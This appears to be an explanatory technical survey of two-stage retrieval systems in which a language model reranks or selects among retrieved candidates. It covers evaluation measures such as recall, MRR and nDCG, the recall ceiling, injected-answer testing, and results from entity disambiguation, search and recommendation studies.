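# Using language models to choose among retrieved candidates

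## The two-stage design and the measures used to judge it

Search engines, chatbots that answer from documents, and programs that match names to database entries often work in two steps. First, a method that needs little computation, called the retriever or first stage, searches the whole collection and returns a short candidate list of k items, where k may be 5, 16 or 1,000, depending on the system. The order of this list is the first-stage order. A large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, then reads the list. The model is called a reranker if it sorts the list again and a selector if it picks one candidate as the answer.

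### Why the model does not read the whole collection

The most obvious reason for using two stages is the amount of text a language model would otherwise have to read. MS MARCO, a public collection of web passages that is a standard test for search systems, holds about 8.8 million passages averaging 73.1 words each, according to *Injecting the BM25 Score as Text Improves BERT-Based Re-rankers* (2023). That is about 643 million words. Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *You don't need long context* that an English word averages about 1.33 tokens, so the collection contains roughly 856 million tokens.

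The model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a limit of 922,000 input tokens per request, so a single query would need about 930 full requests. The price is $10 per million input tokens, or $20 for prompts above 272,000 tokens, so each query would cost about $17,000, or half that with shorter prompts. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing* lists Gemini 4 Neon at $3 per million, which would reduce the cost to about $2,600. Both companies give steep discounts on text they have already processed and stored, but each query would still cost more than $100.

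A short list makes the cost far lower. Gruber (2026), in *Decision Models as Rerankers*, counted the tokens for TREC Deep Learning 2019, a set of test queries over the same MS MARCO passages. One query with 100 candidates came to 9,966 tokens. At GPT-6 Astra's price, that is about ten cents per query, or $100 per thousand queries. The specialised model in Gruber's test costs $0.20 per thousand.

If a collection is small enough to fit into one request, letting the model read all of it may well give better answers than retrieval. In *Beyond the Context Window* (2026), a model with the full text scored 58.4% on LongBench v2, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, against 41.2% for a simple retrieval system. The simple system was a weak baseline, though, and full reading cost about 8 cents per query. A third system tried retrieval first and sent only 18.2% of the queries on to full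 reading. It kept 97.4% of the accuracy of full reading for 2.4 cents per query. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which the buyer pays for extra input tokens to lower the risk that retrieval misses the evidence.

Quality is a second reason, but the evidence for it is weaker. *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?* (2024) introduced LOFT, a benchmark for putting a whole collection into the prompt, and tested retrieval only up to a million tokens. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) summarizes the results: reading everything was about level with retrieval at 128,000 tokens and noticeably worse at a million. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small model of 0.6 billion parameters to read a collection and return the number of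 the right passage. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 passages to 0.2% with 10,000, which is close to a million tokens. The model's attention, the mechanism that weights the parts of the input, had spread over so many irrelevant passages that in one layer the right passage's share of the output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Two changes to the attention raised accuracy to 20.0%, against 20.2% for an embedding search built on the same base model. On a separate test designed to be hard for embeddings, the modified model scored 13.5% against 2.9%. Results from 2024 models and one very small 2026 model can't settle what the largest current models would do, but the argument from cost doesn't depend on these results.

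### One query through both stages

A retriever needs little computation per query because it does most of its processing before any query arrives. BM25, the standard keyword method, keeps an index of which documents contain which words. It scores a document higher the more of the query's words it contains, with extra weight for rare words and a correction for document length. Embedding search turns every document into a vector in advance, turns the query into a vector when it arrives, and returns the documents with the nearest vectors. Collaborative filtering, common in recommendation, scores items by what people with similar histories chose, so it doesn't need to read any text.

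A cross-encoder reads the query and one document together, so each word of the query can affect how the model interprets each word of the document. *Towards Retrieval Augmented Generation in High-Energy and Astroparticle Physics* (2026) says this is why a cross-encoder's relevance scores are more accurate than those from separate embeddings. Reading them together also keeps the method from scaling, because the system cannot compute any scores until it has the query. A language model with the candidates in its prompt has the same strength and limitation.

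*Select, Don't Train* (Polat, Daza and colleagues, 2026) addresses entity disambiguation, the task of deciding which encyclopedia entry a name in a text refers to. In one example, the name is "England" in a news report of a football match. In one version of the system, the retriever is BM25, which compares the name and some of the surrounding words with the titles and descriptions of Wikipedia entries and returns the top 16. These include England the country and the England national football team. The retriever only has to get the team onto the list, not rank it first.

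The second stage is a prompt containing the report, with hash signs around the name, and the 16 candidates, each with an ID number, a title and a description. The instructions are to reply with only the ID of the best match, or with the words "None of the candidates". Here the right reply is the team's ID. In several such cases the selector, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, chose the country instead, although the text clearly described a sports match. Retrieval had supplied the correct candidate, so the error was entirely in the second stage.

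For "CHINA" in a report on the 1996 Asian Cup, BM25 returned the country, its history, its economy and Taiwan, along with the novelist China Miéville, the pop group China Crisis and bone china. A person would reject half of these at a glance, but BM25 cannot, because the word matches. Averaged over the nine test sets that Polat and colleagues used, BM25 ranked the right entry first for 65.7% of the names and in the first 16 for 90.4%. A selector can improve on the first figure by choosing the right entry when it is lower on the list, but it cannot help when that entry is missing from the list.

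Some systems add steps to the two-stage design. *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) has a language model score each retrieved candidate separately, keeps the best few, and then has a model choose among them. The question-answering pipeline in *Passage Re-ranking with BERT* (Nogueira and Cho, 2019) retrieves perhaps a thousand passages, reranks them, and passes the top ten or fifty to a module that produces the answer.

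### Three jobs for the model

A system can ask the language model to reorder the list of retrieved candidates, pick one candidate from it, or predict an answer using the list as a hint. Reordering should return every candidate exactly once, and picking should return one of them. In both cases, an item from outside the list is an error. When the list is only a hint, the model may give an answer that isn't on it, and that answer may be correct.

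The prompts for picking and for predicting can look almost the same, so it is easy to build one while meaning to build the other. Knowledge-graph completion shows the difference. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as a drug, the relation "treats" and a disease, and completion means filling in the missing entity at one end. *DrKGC* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a lightweight model scores the possible entities, the top k go into the prompt, and the language model has to choose among them. Xiao and colleagues restrict the model partly because unrestricted models tend to fall back on generic answers from their training data. Other systems that they review ask the model the question directly and match whatever it writes to an entity in the graph. If such a system added the candidate list as a suggestion, the model would still be predicting. It could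 recover an answer that the retriever missed, but somebody would then have to check that the answer exists in the graph.

This design has six main uses. In search, the model reorders results to put the most useful pages first. In question answering from retrieved passages, a reranker selects the few passages that the answering model will use as evidence. In entity disambiguation, the model picks one entry for each name. In knowledge-graph completion, it fills in the missing end of a fact, usually from a list of likely entities. In recommendation, collaborative filtering might retrieve a hundred films, which the language model then reorders for one viewer. In label assignment, the retriever finds plausible codes or categories in a large set, and the model picks the one that fits the text.

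### The measures, on one list

Suppose the retriever returns five candidates for "England" in the match report (an invented list, to keep the numbers small):

1. England, the country
2. England cricket team
3. England national football team
4. Kingdom of England
5. New England

The third candidate is right. Recall@k is the number of relevant items in the top k divided by the number of relevant items in the whole collection. When a query has only one right answer, its recall@k is either 0 or 1. Here recall@2 is 0, and recall@3 and recall@5 are both 1. The average over many such queries is the share whose right answer is in the top k, which papers on knowledge graphs usually call Hits@k.

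Top-1 accuracy is the share of queries with the right answer in first place. This query contributes 0. When each query has one right answer, top-1 accuracy and recall@1 are equal.

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first right answer, so 1/3 here. Mean reciprocal rank, or MRR, is the average of the reciprocal ranks over all queries. If a second query had its right answer in first place, the MRR of the two would be (1/3 + 1)/2, or 0.67. In MRR@10, a query scores 0 if no right answer appears in the first ten results.

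Most papers on reranking report nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. Each of the first ten items adds its relevance grade divided by log₂(position + 1), so lower-ranked items count for less. Dividing the total by the total for the best possible order gives a score between 0 and 1. The football team has grade 1 and, in third place, adds 1/log₂(4), or 0.5. In first place it would have added 1/log₂(2), or 1, so the nDCG@10 is 0.5.

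Here is what happens to each measure if a reranker moves the football team up:

| Measure | Third place | Second place | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1 |
| nDCG@10 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 |

Recall@5 cannot change, because reordering five candidates does not change which ones are in the set. In the middle column, moving the correct candidate from third to second place raises nDCG@10 by 0.13. This helps someone reading ten search results a little, but a system that must return a single database entry still returns the wrong one. A better nDCG@10 is therefore poor evidence that a model will make a good selector.

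The measures differ more when a search has several relevant passages. Suppose the retriever puts two relevant passages in third and fifth place and misses one more. Recall@5 is then 2/3. The two passages contribute 0.50 and 0.39, and the ideal order of all three would give 2.13, so nDCG@10 is 0.42. A perfect reranker could raise this only to 0.77, because the ideal order still includes the missed passage. Some test sets also grade relevance, such as TREC Deep Learning, which uses grades from 0 to 3 (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025, *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?*). The gain is commonly either the grade itself or 2^grade − 1, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. Many papers also multiply their scores by 100.

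Selection accuracy is also useful for judging a selector. It is the share of queries answered correctly among those whose right answer is in the list. If the list contains the right answer for 90 out of 100 queries and the model picks it for 81 of those 90, selection accuracy is 90% and top-1 accuracy is 81%. A builder could not work out which stage to repair from top-1 accuracy alone.

### From BERT to decision models

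In 2019 Nogueira and Cho trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to rerank passages as a cross-encoder, which takes the query with one passage at a time and outputs the probability that the passage is relevant. Reranking BM25's top 1,000 passages raised MRR@10 on MS MARCO from 16.5 to 35.8 (out of 100). *Is ChatGPT Good at Search?* (2023) introduced RankGPT, which needed no training for the task. It gave a general model numbered passages and had it write out their order, in the form "[2] > [3] > [1]". On the 43 queries of TREC Deep Learning 2019, BM25 had an nDCG@10 of 50.6, the BERT reranker 70.5 and GPT-4 75.6. That is a small test set, but GPT-4 also beat the BERT reranker on average over eight test sets from other fields, 53.7 to 47.2. However, writing out an order is slow, and a program then has to parse the text. In September 2026 the company TypeSafe AI introduced what are now called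 decision models, which return a probability for each of a set of fixed options and write no text. Two months later Gruber compared 19 of them with nine dedicated rerankers on 35 test sets, and the best decision models matched the best commercial rerankers at 20 to 45% of the cost.

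## Measuring how far retrieval limits the result

When each query has one right answer, recall@k and selection accuracy together determine how often a selector is right, because the retriever has to find the answer and the model then has to pick it. If R(k) is recall@k and S(k) is selection accuracy, then

accuracy = R(k) × S(k)

The formula is exact on any set of queries if R and S are both measured on that set. It can fail when R and S are averaged over several test sets, because the product of two averages generally differs from the average of the products.

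*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a system at Alibaba Cloud that picks a software tool for an AI agent out of 3,616. With five candidates per query, the retriever found the right tool for 86.4% of queries, which is R. The model chose correctly for 87.6% of those queries, so the whole system was 75.7% accurate. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Retrieval Bottlenecks in LLM-Based Cold-Start Recommendation* (Dong, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for recommendation, but counts a success whenever the right item reaches the top ten.

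The formula gives a query no credit if its answer is missing from the list. That is correct for a selector, but a model that uses the list only as a hint may still produce the right answer from its own knowledge. If G is its accuracy on the queries whose answer is missing, then

accuracy = R(k) × S(k) + (1 − R(k)) × G

Suppose the retrieved list contains the right answer for 80% of queries (R), the model picks the right answer 90% of the time when it is listed (S), and the model answers correctly 30% of the time when it is not (G). Accuracy is then 72% + 6%, or 78%. A builder should measure G on the queries whose answers are missing from the list. The model's accuracy when it answers all queries without a list is a poor substitute, because the queries a retriever fails on may be about obscure things that the model doesn't know either, and a list of wrong candidates may mislead it.

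The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much better retrieval or selection would improve accuracy. In *Enrich-Retrieve-Rank*, Sorathiya, Zhang and Akhbari (2026) tested a tool-choosing system on a registry of 7,278 tools. On a sample of 100 queries, recall was about 0.56 and selection accuracy about 0.70, for an overall accuracy of 0.39. A perfect selector would raise overall accuracy to about 0.56, while a perfect retriever would raise it to about 0.70 if selection accuracy stayed the same.

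The reranker's selection accuracy may well change when the retriever improves. On the full set of 7,961 queries, Sorathiya and colleagues replaced BM25 with an embedding search, and recall@15 rose from 0.549 to 0.625. At a selection accuracy of 0.70, this should have added about 5 points of overall accuracy, but overall accuracy rose by only 0.9 points, from 0.388 to 0.397. They describe the reranker's accuracy as flat across retrievers, but their figures suggest that it fell from roughly 0.71 to 0.64. These values are approximate because some queries have more than one right tool. Perhaps the newly found tools belonged to harder queries, or the embedding search also brought in wrong tools that looked more like the right one. Either way, the estimate for a perfect retriever is optimistic because it assumes that selection accuracy stays the same.

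### The recall ceiling

Since S cannot exceed 1, a selector's accuracy cannot exceed R. Recall after reranking cannot exceed R either. *LUCid* (2026) explains that the top m items of the reranked list all come from the k retrieved items, so they cannot include more relevant items than those k.

*The Recall Ceiling of LLM Recommendation Reranking* (Wang, 2026) proves a more general version that also covers nDCG. It shows that a reranker's average score cannot exceed that of an ideal reranker, which puts every relevant item it is given at the top. This holds for any measure in which a relevant item adds to the score and adds less the lower it is ranked.

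A relevant item that the retriever missed never appears in the output, so it adds nothing to the score. The score then depends on how the reranker arranges the relevant items it received. The best arrangement puts the most relevant items at the top, where the weights are largest, because a sum of products is largest when the largest factors are paired with each other, by the rearrangement inequality.

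When each query has one right answer, an ideal reranker gets an nDCG@10 of 1 if the answer is among the candidates and 0 if it isn't, so its average score equals the candidates' recall. On Amazon Movies, one of Wang's datasets, the first 100 candidates contained the right item for 2.95% of users. No reranker of those candidates can have an nDCG@10 above .0295.

When a query has several relevant items, the highest possible nDCG differs from recall. In the earlier example, the retriever found two of the three relevant passages, so recall was 0.67, but a perfect reranker could still reach an nDCG@10 of 0.77. Using recall as the ceiling for nDCG would therefore set it too low.

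Wang readily agrees that the theorem will surprise nobody who has built such a system. Its use is that it gives a number, and that it shows which recall figure to take. The relevant list is the window, meaning the candidates that actually reach the model. Wang's retriever returned 100 products, but the prompts for general language models contained only the first 30, and the other 70 stayed below them in their old order. On Amazon Beauty, recall was 8.23% at 100 and 3.21% at 30. An earlier version of the paper used the first figure as the ceiling for models that saw 30 candidates, and so made them look about 2.6 times worse than they were. (The proof also needs the window to be at least as long as the part of the ranking that the measure scores. If the model reorders only five candidates, an untouched item in seventh place can still add to nDCG@10.)

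A prompt limit can shrink the window of candidates without anyone noticing. For comparison with their own system, Sorathiya and colleagues put the whole tool registry into the prompt in alphabetical order, up to 480,000 characters. With the full registry of 7,278 tools, the limit silently removed 4,023, so the model could not have chosen any of those.

Wang divides a reranker's score by its ceiling, the highest score the retrieved candidates allow, and calls the result the utilisation ratio. For top-1 accuracy with one right answer, this ratio is the same as selection accuracy. For nDCG, it is the average score on the queries where a right answer was retrieved. On Amazon Beauty, seven general language models had ratios between 4.9% and 15.7%. Wang concludes that both stages fail, because retrieval sets a low ceiling and the models score far below it.

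The evidence for the second failure is weak. The test had 500 users, and 3.21% of 500 is 16 people. Shuffling 30 candidates at random would give an average nDCG@10 of about .151 when one of them is right, so the best of the seven models did only about as well as chance. With 16 users, none of the seven clearly differs from chance in either direction. Wang does not interpret the ratios for the other two main datasets because they rest on only five or six users each. The study clearly shows low recall, which leaves too few cases to judge how well the models select.

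### How much recall varies between tasks

In Wang's eight datasets, which cover products, films and news, recall@100 was between 2% and 19%. Dong and colleagues found similar figures in five domains, where the best standard retriever had the right item in its top 200 for 4.6% to 22.9% of test cases. This was largely because 32% to 91% of the right items were new. Nobody had bought, rated or clicked on them in the training data, so collaborative filtering had no interactions to learn from. Text search doesn't always solve this. In *Diagnosing LLM-based Rerankers in Cold-Start Recommender Systems* (2026), a study of film recommendation, an embedding search had a recall@50 of 4.1%, and the median position of the right film was 6,717.

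Recall is usually much higher when the query describes the answer. For entity disambiguation, Polat and colleagues had 90.4% with 16 candidates. *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% with 20. Its system ranked a correct entity first for 36.7% of all queries and in the top ten for 74.3%. Those figures are 46% and 93% of the queries for which a correct entity was among the candidates. The model therefore usually ranked a correct entity near the top but often failed to put it first, which matters a great deal for a system that must return one entity.

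Two systems that do the same task can make most of their errors at different stages. At Alibaba Cloud, with the 15 candidates the company uses in production, recall was 98.2% and accuracy was 81.4%. Retrieval accounted for 1.8 points of the error and selection for 16.8, so a better retriever could barely help. In the registry that Sorathiya and colleagues studied, about 70% of the errors came from retrieval.

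### One retriever with three models

*ECHO*, a privacy study by Wang and Luo (October 2026), lets us compare several models under the same retrieval ceiling. Researchers who review papers for a conference have often submitted one of their own. Wang and Luo try to link an anonymous review to the reviewer's own submission, which would narrow the reviewer's identity down to that paper's authors. They took 298 signed reviews from the publisher F1000 and removed the names. The median review had 414 possible submissions.

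The first stage of their system, ECHO, compares the review with each submission's title, abstract, and published author reply to reviewers. It computes 46 similarity scores for subject matter and writing style and combines them into one ranking. A language model then compares the review with each of the top 20 submissions in turn and scores from 0 to 100 how likely it is that the same person wrote both.

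The right submission was in the top 20 for 67.4% of the reviews. Using only the language model's score to order those 20, top-1 accuracy was 24.8% with GPT-6 Luna, 36.9% with Claude Opus 5.5 and 57.0% with GPT-6 Astra. All four figures come from the same 298 reviews and the same lists, so it is legitimate to divide one by another. In numbers of reviews:

| Model | Correct | Share of the 201 retrievable | Retrieval errors | Selection errors |
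|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 74 | 37% | 97 | 127 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 110 | 55% | 97 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 170 | 85% | 97 | 31 |

With GPT-6 Luna, most errors come from the model, so it is worth trying a better one. With GPT-6 Astra, three quarters of the errors come from retrieval, and replacing it with a flawless model would add only 31 correct answers to its 170. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is probably too low, because its safeguards blocked 551 of the 5,957 comparisons. They blocked every comparison for 31 reviews, which therefore got no ranking.

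The final version of ECHO blends the model's score with the first-stage score. This raised top-1 accuracy to 34.6% for GPT-6 Luna and 44.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, and left it about the same for GPT-6 Astra, at 56.4%. The right submission was in the top 20 for 67.4% of reviews with all three models, because reranking only changes the order of the retrieved candidates.

Wang and Luo also removed the retrieval ceiling for 20 of the reviews by having GPT-6 Astra score every possible submission. The right submission ranked in the top ten for 19 reviews, whereas ECHO's first stage had included it in the list for only 16. The text therefore contained enough evidence to find submissions that the first stage had missed. But the model ranked the right submission first for 14 reviews with the full set and for 15 with ECHO. With only 20 reviews, a difference of one means nothing. Still, the results show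 no sign that a higher ceiling alone improves top-1 accuracy, since the model also had to reject hundreds more wrong submissions. Full scoring cost $228 for the 20 reviews, compared with $9.60 for ECHO.

### Tests that put the right answer in the list

Some researchers avoid the retrieval problem with injected-answer evaluation, in which they put the right answer in the candidate list themselves. Typically they mix one item the user chose with others the user didn't, and ask the model to rank them. This guarantees 100% recall, so the score doesn't measure retrieval.

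Wang compared this kind of test with a realistic one, using 500 users from each of three Amazon datasets. For each user, Wang held back the last product and had collaborative filtering retrieve 100 candidates. In the realistic test, a small model, Gemma3-4B, reranked whatever the retriever had found. In the injected test, the list always contained the held-back product. These are the nDCG@10 scores, with the ceiling for a model that sees all 100 candidates:

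| Dataset | Products | Ceiling | Realistic | Injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 1,416 | .0823 | .0065 | .0856 |
| Movies | 53,709 | .0295 | .0067 | .1039 |
| Electronics | 28,981 | .0224 | .0050 | .0971 |

The realistic scores are 92% to 95% lower. All three injected scores are above the ceiling, so no reranker could have achieved them with the candidates the retriever actually supplied.

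Missing answers are enough to explain the drop. If the model ranked equally well in both tests, its realistic score would be the injected score times recall. That gives .0070 for Beauty, close to the actual .0065. For Movies and Electronics it gives .0031 and .0022, both below the actual scores. These differences are small in absolute terms, since moving one user's product from outside the top ten to first place adds .002 to the average.

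Wang's claim that the injected scores are evidence of "genuine ranking capability" is harder to accept. Whether the scores are good depends on where the injected product was placed, which Wang does not report. A random order of 100 candidates would score about .045 on average, so scores of .086 to .104 would be about twice chance. But if the product was always among the 30 candidates given to the model, chance is .151 and the model did worse than a random order. In the Electronics dataset, products have codes instead of titles, so the model had nothing meaningful to rank them by, yet it scored higher there than on Beauty, where it had titles. The product's place in the list, or some other feature of the set-up, must account for at least the Electronics score. The finding that injection hides the retrieval problem still holds, although the exact size of the gap may depend on the placement.

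Wang checked seven published works on language models, nearly all of them about recommendation, and two guarantee that the right answer is among the candidates. LLMRank mixes it with sampled items in a list of 20, and LLM-Rec does the same in a list of 1,001. LLMRank also includes a test on candidates that were actually retrieved. RankGPT, the listwise method from 2023, reranks BM25's actual top 100, so this criticism doesn't apply to it. An earlier version of Wang's paper applied the criticism to nearly all of the literature, but the final version withdraws that claim.

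Wang also defends injection for a limited purpose. If every reranker gets the same list and the right answer is always in it, differences in their scores reflect ranking rather than luck in retrieval. Injection also produces many more usable cases. On Movies, a prompt that asked directly for a ranking scored .0814 in the injected test, and a basic reasoning prompt scored .0535. In the realistic test, every prompt scored .004 or lower, which was too low to distinguish between them.

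This defence is reasonable, but the result also depends on which wrong answers the researcher puts in the list. Dong and colleagues tried two ways of sampling them on Amazon Video Games. When they drew wrong items uniformly, the best collaborative method put the right item in the top ten in 15.7% of cases, and the language model in 14.3%. When they drew popular items more often and kept the right items the same, the best collaborative method scored 8.4% and the language model 17.1%. A fair comparison for a particular system therefore needs to use the wrong answers that its own retriever returns.

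A score can also leave out retrieval failures without any injection. *RE³RANK* (Yan, Murawaki and colleagues, 2026) reports a recall@3 of 76.7% for its reranker, averaged over nine test sets. The denominator is the number of relevant passages in the retrieved list of 50, not in the whole collection. This is a sensible and clearly defined way to judge a reranker, but a builder who wants to know how often the whole system finds the evidence also needs the retriever's recall. The knowledge-graph study by Wang, Lin and colleagues instead gives a query zero if the retriever found none of its correct entities. The two kinds of score can differ by a large factor for the same system.

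### Finding the stage that caused each error

To diagnose a system, a builder needs a sample of queries with known correct answers and, for each query, a record of the candidates retrieved, the exact prompt and the model's reply. A few hundred queries are enough for a first estimate. With ECHO's 298 queries, the margin of error on a recall of 67.4% is about 5 points.

Recall should be measured on queries like those the system will receive. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* (2026) describes a system for tip-of-the-tongue search, in which people half remember something but cannot name it. Its first stage often had a recall@1000 above 0.80 on the development queries, but only 0.63 on the test queries. Anyone relying on the development figure would have greatly overestimated what the later stages could achieve.

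Recall at the size of the window is the first thing to compute, because a selector's accuracy cannot exceed it. If the product needs 90% accuracy and recall is 80%, comparing prompts or models is pointless until recall improves. The accuracy that the application needs is a better standard for recall than the general categories Wang proposes, which range from "critical" below 5% to "adequate" from 30%. Those categories may suit recommendation, where several products could please the same user, but a system that matches names to database entries would be useless with 30% recall.

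Next, each wrong answer goes to the earliest stage that failed:

- If the right answer is not among the retrieved candidates, it is a retrieval error.
- If the retriever found it but the prompt doesn't contain it, the code that builds the prompt is at fault, usually because of a length limit.
- If the prompt contains it and the model chose something else, it is a selection error.

If the correct answer is not among the retrieved candidates, a reply of "none of the candidates" still counts as a retrieval error here, although it may do much less harm than a wrong pick.

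Reading some of the retrieval errors by hand is worthwhile because the labels may be incomplete. The registry that Sorathiya and colleagues used contains near-duplicate tools, so the system may sometimes have returned a tool that would have worked just as well as the labelled one. The problem is more serious in document search. Schwartz, Vasilyev and Sawaya (2025) point out in *How important is Recall for Measuring Retrieval Quality?* that nobody usually knows how many documents in a large and changing collection are relevant to a query, so recall can't be computed. Tasks with a single right answer mostly avoid this problem, because one only has to check whether that answer is in the retrieved list.

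If most errors come from retrieval, injection becomes useful again. The builder can take only the missing-answer queries, replace one wrong candidate in each list with the right answer at a random position, keep the retriever's other candidates, and run the model again. The share that the model now gets right is an estimate of how much a better retriever would gain, without assuming that these queries are as easy as the rest.

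## Deciding whether a language model will improve on the existing order

The retriever already ranks its candidates, so a system can return the first one without calling a language model. Adding a model is worthwhile only if it picks the right candidate more often than the retriever ranks it first. In published tests, models often do this in search and entity disambiguation, but there is little evidence that they do in recommendation.

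### Gains in entity disambiguation

Polat and colleagues tested their system, RAISED, with three retrievers on the nine test sets of the ZELDA benchmark. They used the same prompt and the same models each time, with 16 candidates per name. One retriever was Wikipedia's own search. Another was BM25, searching a dictionary that comes with ZELDA and lists the entries each name may refer to. The third, VERBALIZED, is a dual encoder, a form of embedding search. Its developers trained it to place a name close to the right entry, so its nearest entry can serve as the answer without a second stage.

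The score is F1, the number of correct picks divided by that number plus half of all false positives and false negatives. A wrong pick is one of each, so F1 equals the share of names answered correctly if the model always picks something. These are the scores with GPT-5.4-mini as the selector, sorted by how well the encoder did alone:

| Test set | Encoder alone | Encoder, then model | BM25, then model |
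|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowLinks Top | 65.9 | 84.8 | 86.8 |
| ShadowLinks Shadow | 66.3 | 83.8 | 74.8 |
| Web pages | 71.5 | 78.7 | 78.8 |
| Tweets | 78.9 | 89.0 | 85.2 |
| News | 88.2 | 92.3 | 89.1 |
| Reddit comments | 88.4 | 89.9 | 94.3 |
| Wikipedia | 90.8 | 89.0 | 75.5 |
| Reddit posts | 92.2 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
| ShadowLinks Tail | 98.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Average | 82.3 | 88.5 | 86.3 |

On average, the model raised the trained encoder's score by 6.2 points. With BM25, which needs no training, the model still scored 4 points higher than the encoder alone. BM25's first candidate was right for only 65.7% of names, so this result depended heavily on the model's choices among the candidates.

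The gain varies widely across the test sets. Two thirds of the 6.2-point average comes from ShadowLinks Top and Shadow, which test names shared by a famous entity and a less famous one. The mean gain on the other seven sets is 2.8 points. The language model improved on the encoder on every set where the encoder scored below 90, and did slightly worse where the encoder scored above 90. A builder working with names that are rarely ambiguous can therefore expect a small gain or none.

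The BM25 result also depends on having a good dictionary. On the Wikipedia test set, BM25 retrieved the right entry for only 77.4% of names, and the full system scored 15 points below the encoder. With candidates from Wikipedia's search, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 82.2, no better than the encoder alone. Polat and colleagues attribute this to poor candidates, such as disambiguation pages, because their recall table lists Wikipedia's search at 93.3%, above BM25's 90.4%. But their abstention table lists the right entry as missing for 12.1% of names, implying a recall of 87.9%. If the lower figure is correct, lower recall explains more than half of the gap to BM25.

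The choice of model also matters. With BM25's candidates, the four models without extra training scored between 82.6 and 86.3. Polat and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples, and it scored 83.8. A 12-billion-parameter model with the same training scored 80.2, lower than the encoder alone.

### Gains in three kinds of search

Statute retrieval means finding the articles of law that apply to a situation, often one described in everyday words. In *LegalMALR*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) retrieved 60 candidate articles of Chinese law per question, then reranked them with either a dedicated reranker of 4 billion parameters or Qwen-Max, a large commercial model not trained for the task. On 309 questions from laypeople, with 55,348 articles to search, MRR@10 was .6305 with the dedicated reranker and .7546 with Qwen-Max. On 118 harder questions, with 79,055 articles,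 the scores were .8171 and .9248.

Those gains may be overstated. Elsewhere in the paper, the same embedding model and small reranker score .6736 on the 309 questions, while a pipeline with a different retriever scores .6306, almost exactly the baseline used here. The harder questions show the same pattern. The gains stand if the retriever was only mislabelled, but if the comparison used two different candidate lists, the gain on the lay questions is closer to .08 than .12. In a second comparison, with a shorter and better list of about 14 candidates, Qwen-Max improved MRR@10 from .6853 to .7367.

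A language model also improved on a smaller reranker in tip-of-the-tongue search. In *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation*, discussed earlier, a 72-billion-parameter model read the first 500 characters of each candidate and reordered a list that a cross-encoder had already sorted. On the test queries, nDCG@10 rose from .3110 to .3706. However, two of the pipeline's embedding models, each used alone to reorder BM25's results, lowered nDCG@10 from .1738 to .1458 and .1361.

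The best-controlled of these studies concerns NASA's Earth-observation data. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Agentic Search to Earth Observation Data Discovery*, took published papers, had a language model turn each abstract into a request for data, and counted the datasets that the paper cited as the right answers. Their retriever combined BM25 with a small neural network trained on such citations. Five language models then reordered the same ten candidates for the same 600 queries:

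| Reranker | MRR | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | .301 | | |
| o4-mini | .322 | +.021 | .082 |
| GPT-5.4 | .332 | +.031 | .022 |
| DeepSeek v4 pro | .337 | +.036 | .007 |
| GPT-5.5 | .339 | +.038 | .003 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | .350 | +.048 | <.001 |

A cross-encoder fine-tuned on the citation data reached an MRR of .321, which was not a significant improvement. But it improved mean average precision, which takes all the cited datasets into account, about as much as GPT-5.5 did.

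Yu and colleagues also tried GPT-5.5 with a weaker retriever that had no citation training. On 200 queries, the model raised that retriever's MRR from .082 to .143, but the trained retriever scored .302 without a language model. In entity disambiguation, by contrast, an untrained retriever plus a model beat a trained encoder. Recall explains the difference, since BM25 had the right entry among its candidates for 90% of names, whereas the weak retriever's top ten contained only 13% of the cited datasets.

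### No gain over collaborative filtering

In Wang's recommendation tests, by contrast, none of the seven language models significantly improved on the order produced by collaborative filtering in any of the three main Amazon datasets. The models ranged from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. For each of 500 users, the model received the titles of collaborative filtering's first 30 products, in that order, along with the titles of products the user had recently chosen.

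On Beauty, the original order had an nDCG@10 of .0051, and the models scored between .0016 and .0051. On Movies, the original order scored .0098, and Qwen3-8B matched it. Llama-3.3-70B had the largest loss, at .0054 (p = .006), and DeepSeek-V3, the largest model, scored .0064 (p = .032). Twenty-one comparisons will produce about one p-value below .05 by chance, and neither loss remains significant after a correction for all 21. Wang also ran two newer DeepSeek V4 models, each with and without reasoning. Three of the four configurations scored 40% to 50% below collaborative filtering on Movies, and those losses remained significant after correction within that test.

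The evidence for these losses is weak, though the tests show no sign of a gain either. By Wang's count, only five or six Movies users had the right product among the 30 that the models saw. Both orders score zero for everyone else, which leaves at most six untied users. With six, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Wang used cannot give a p-value below .031, even if all six moved in the same direction, so the reported p-values are hard to reconcile with the count. A larger run with 1,996 Movies users found a loss of only 2.8% (p = .091).

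Perhaps the models did badly because they saw only the order and not how strongly the filtering method preferred one product over another. To find out, Wang gave GPT-4o-mini each product's rank, filtering score and popularity, and told it that it could use, override or ignore them. These are the results, with Kendall's τ as a measure of how far the model kept the original order (1 means no change and −1 a complete reversal):

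| | Beauty nDCG@10 | Beauty τ | Movies nDCG@10 | Movies τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | .0051 | | .0098 | |
| Model, titles only | .0032 | .881 | .0090 | .848 |
| Model, titles and scores | .0043 | .946 | .0096 | .931 |

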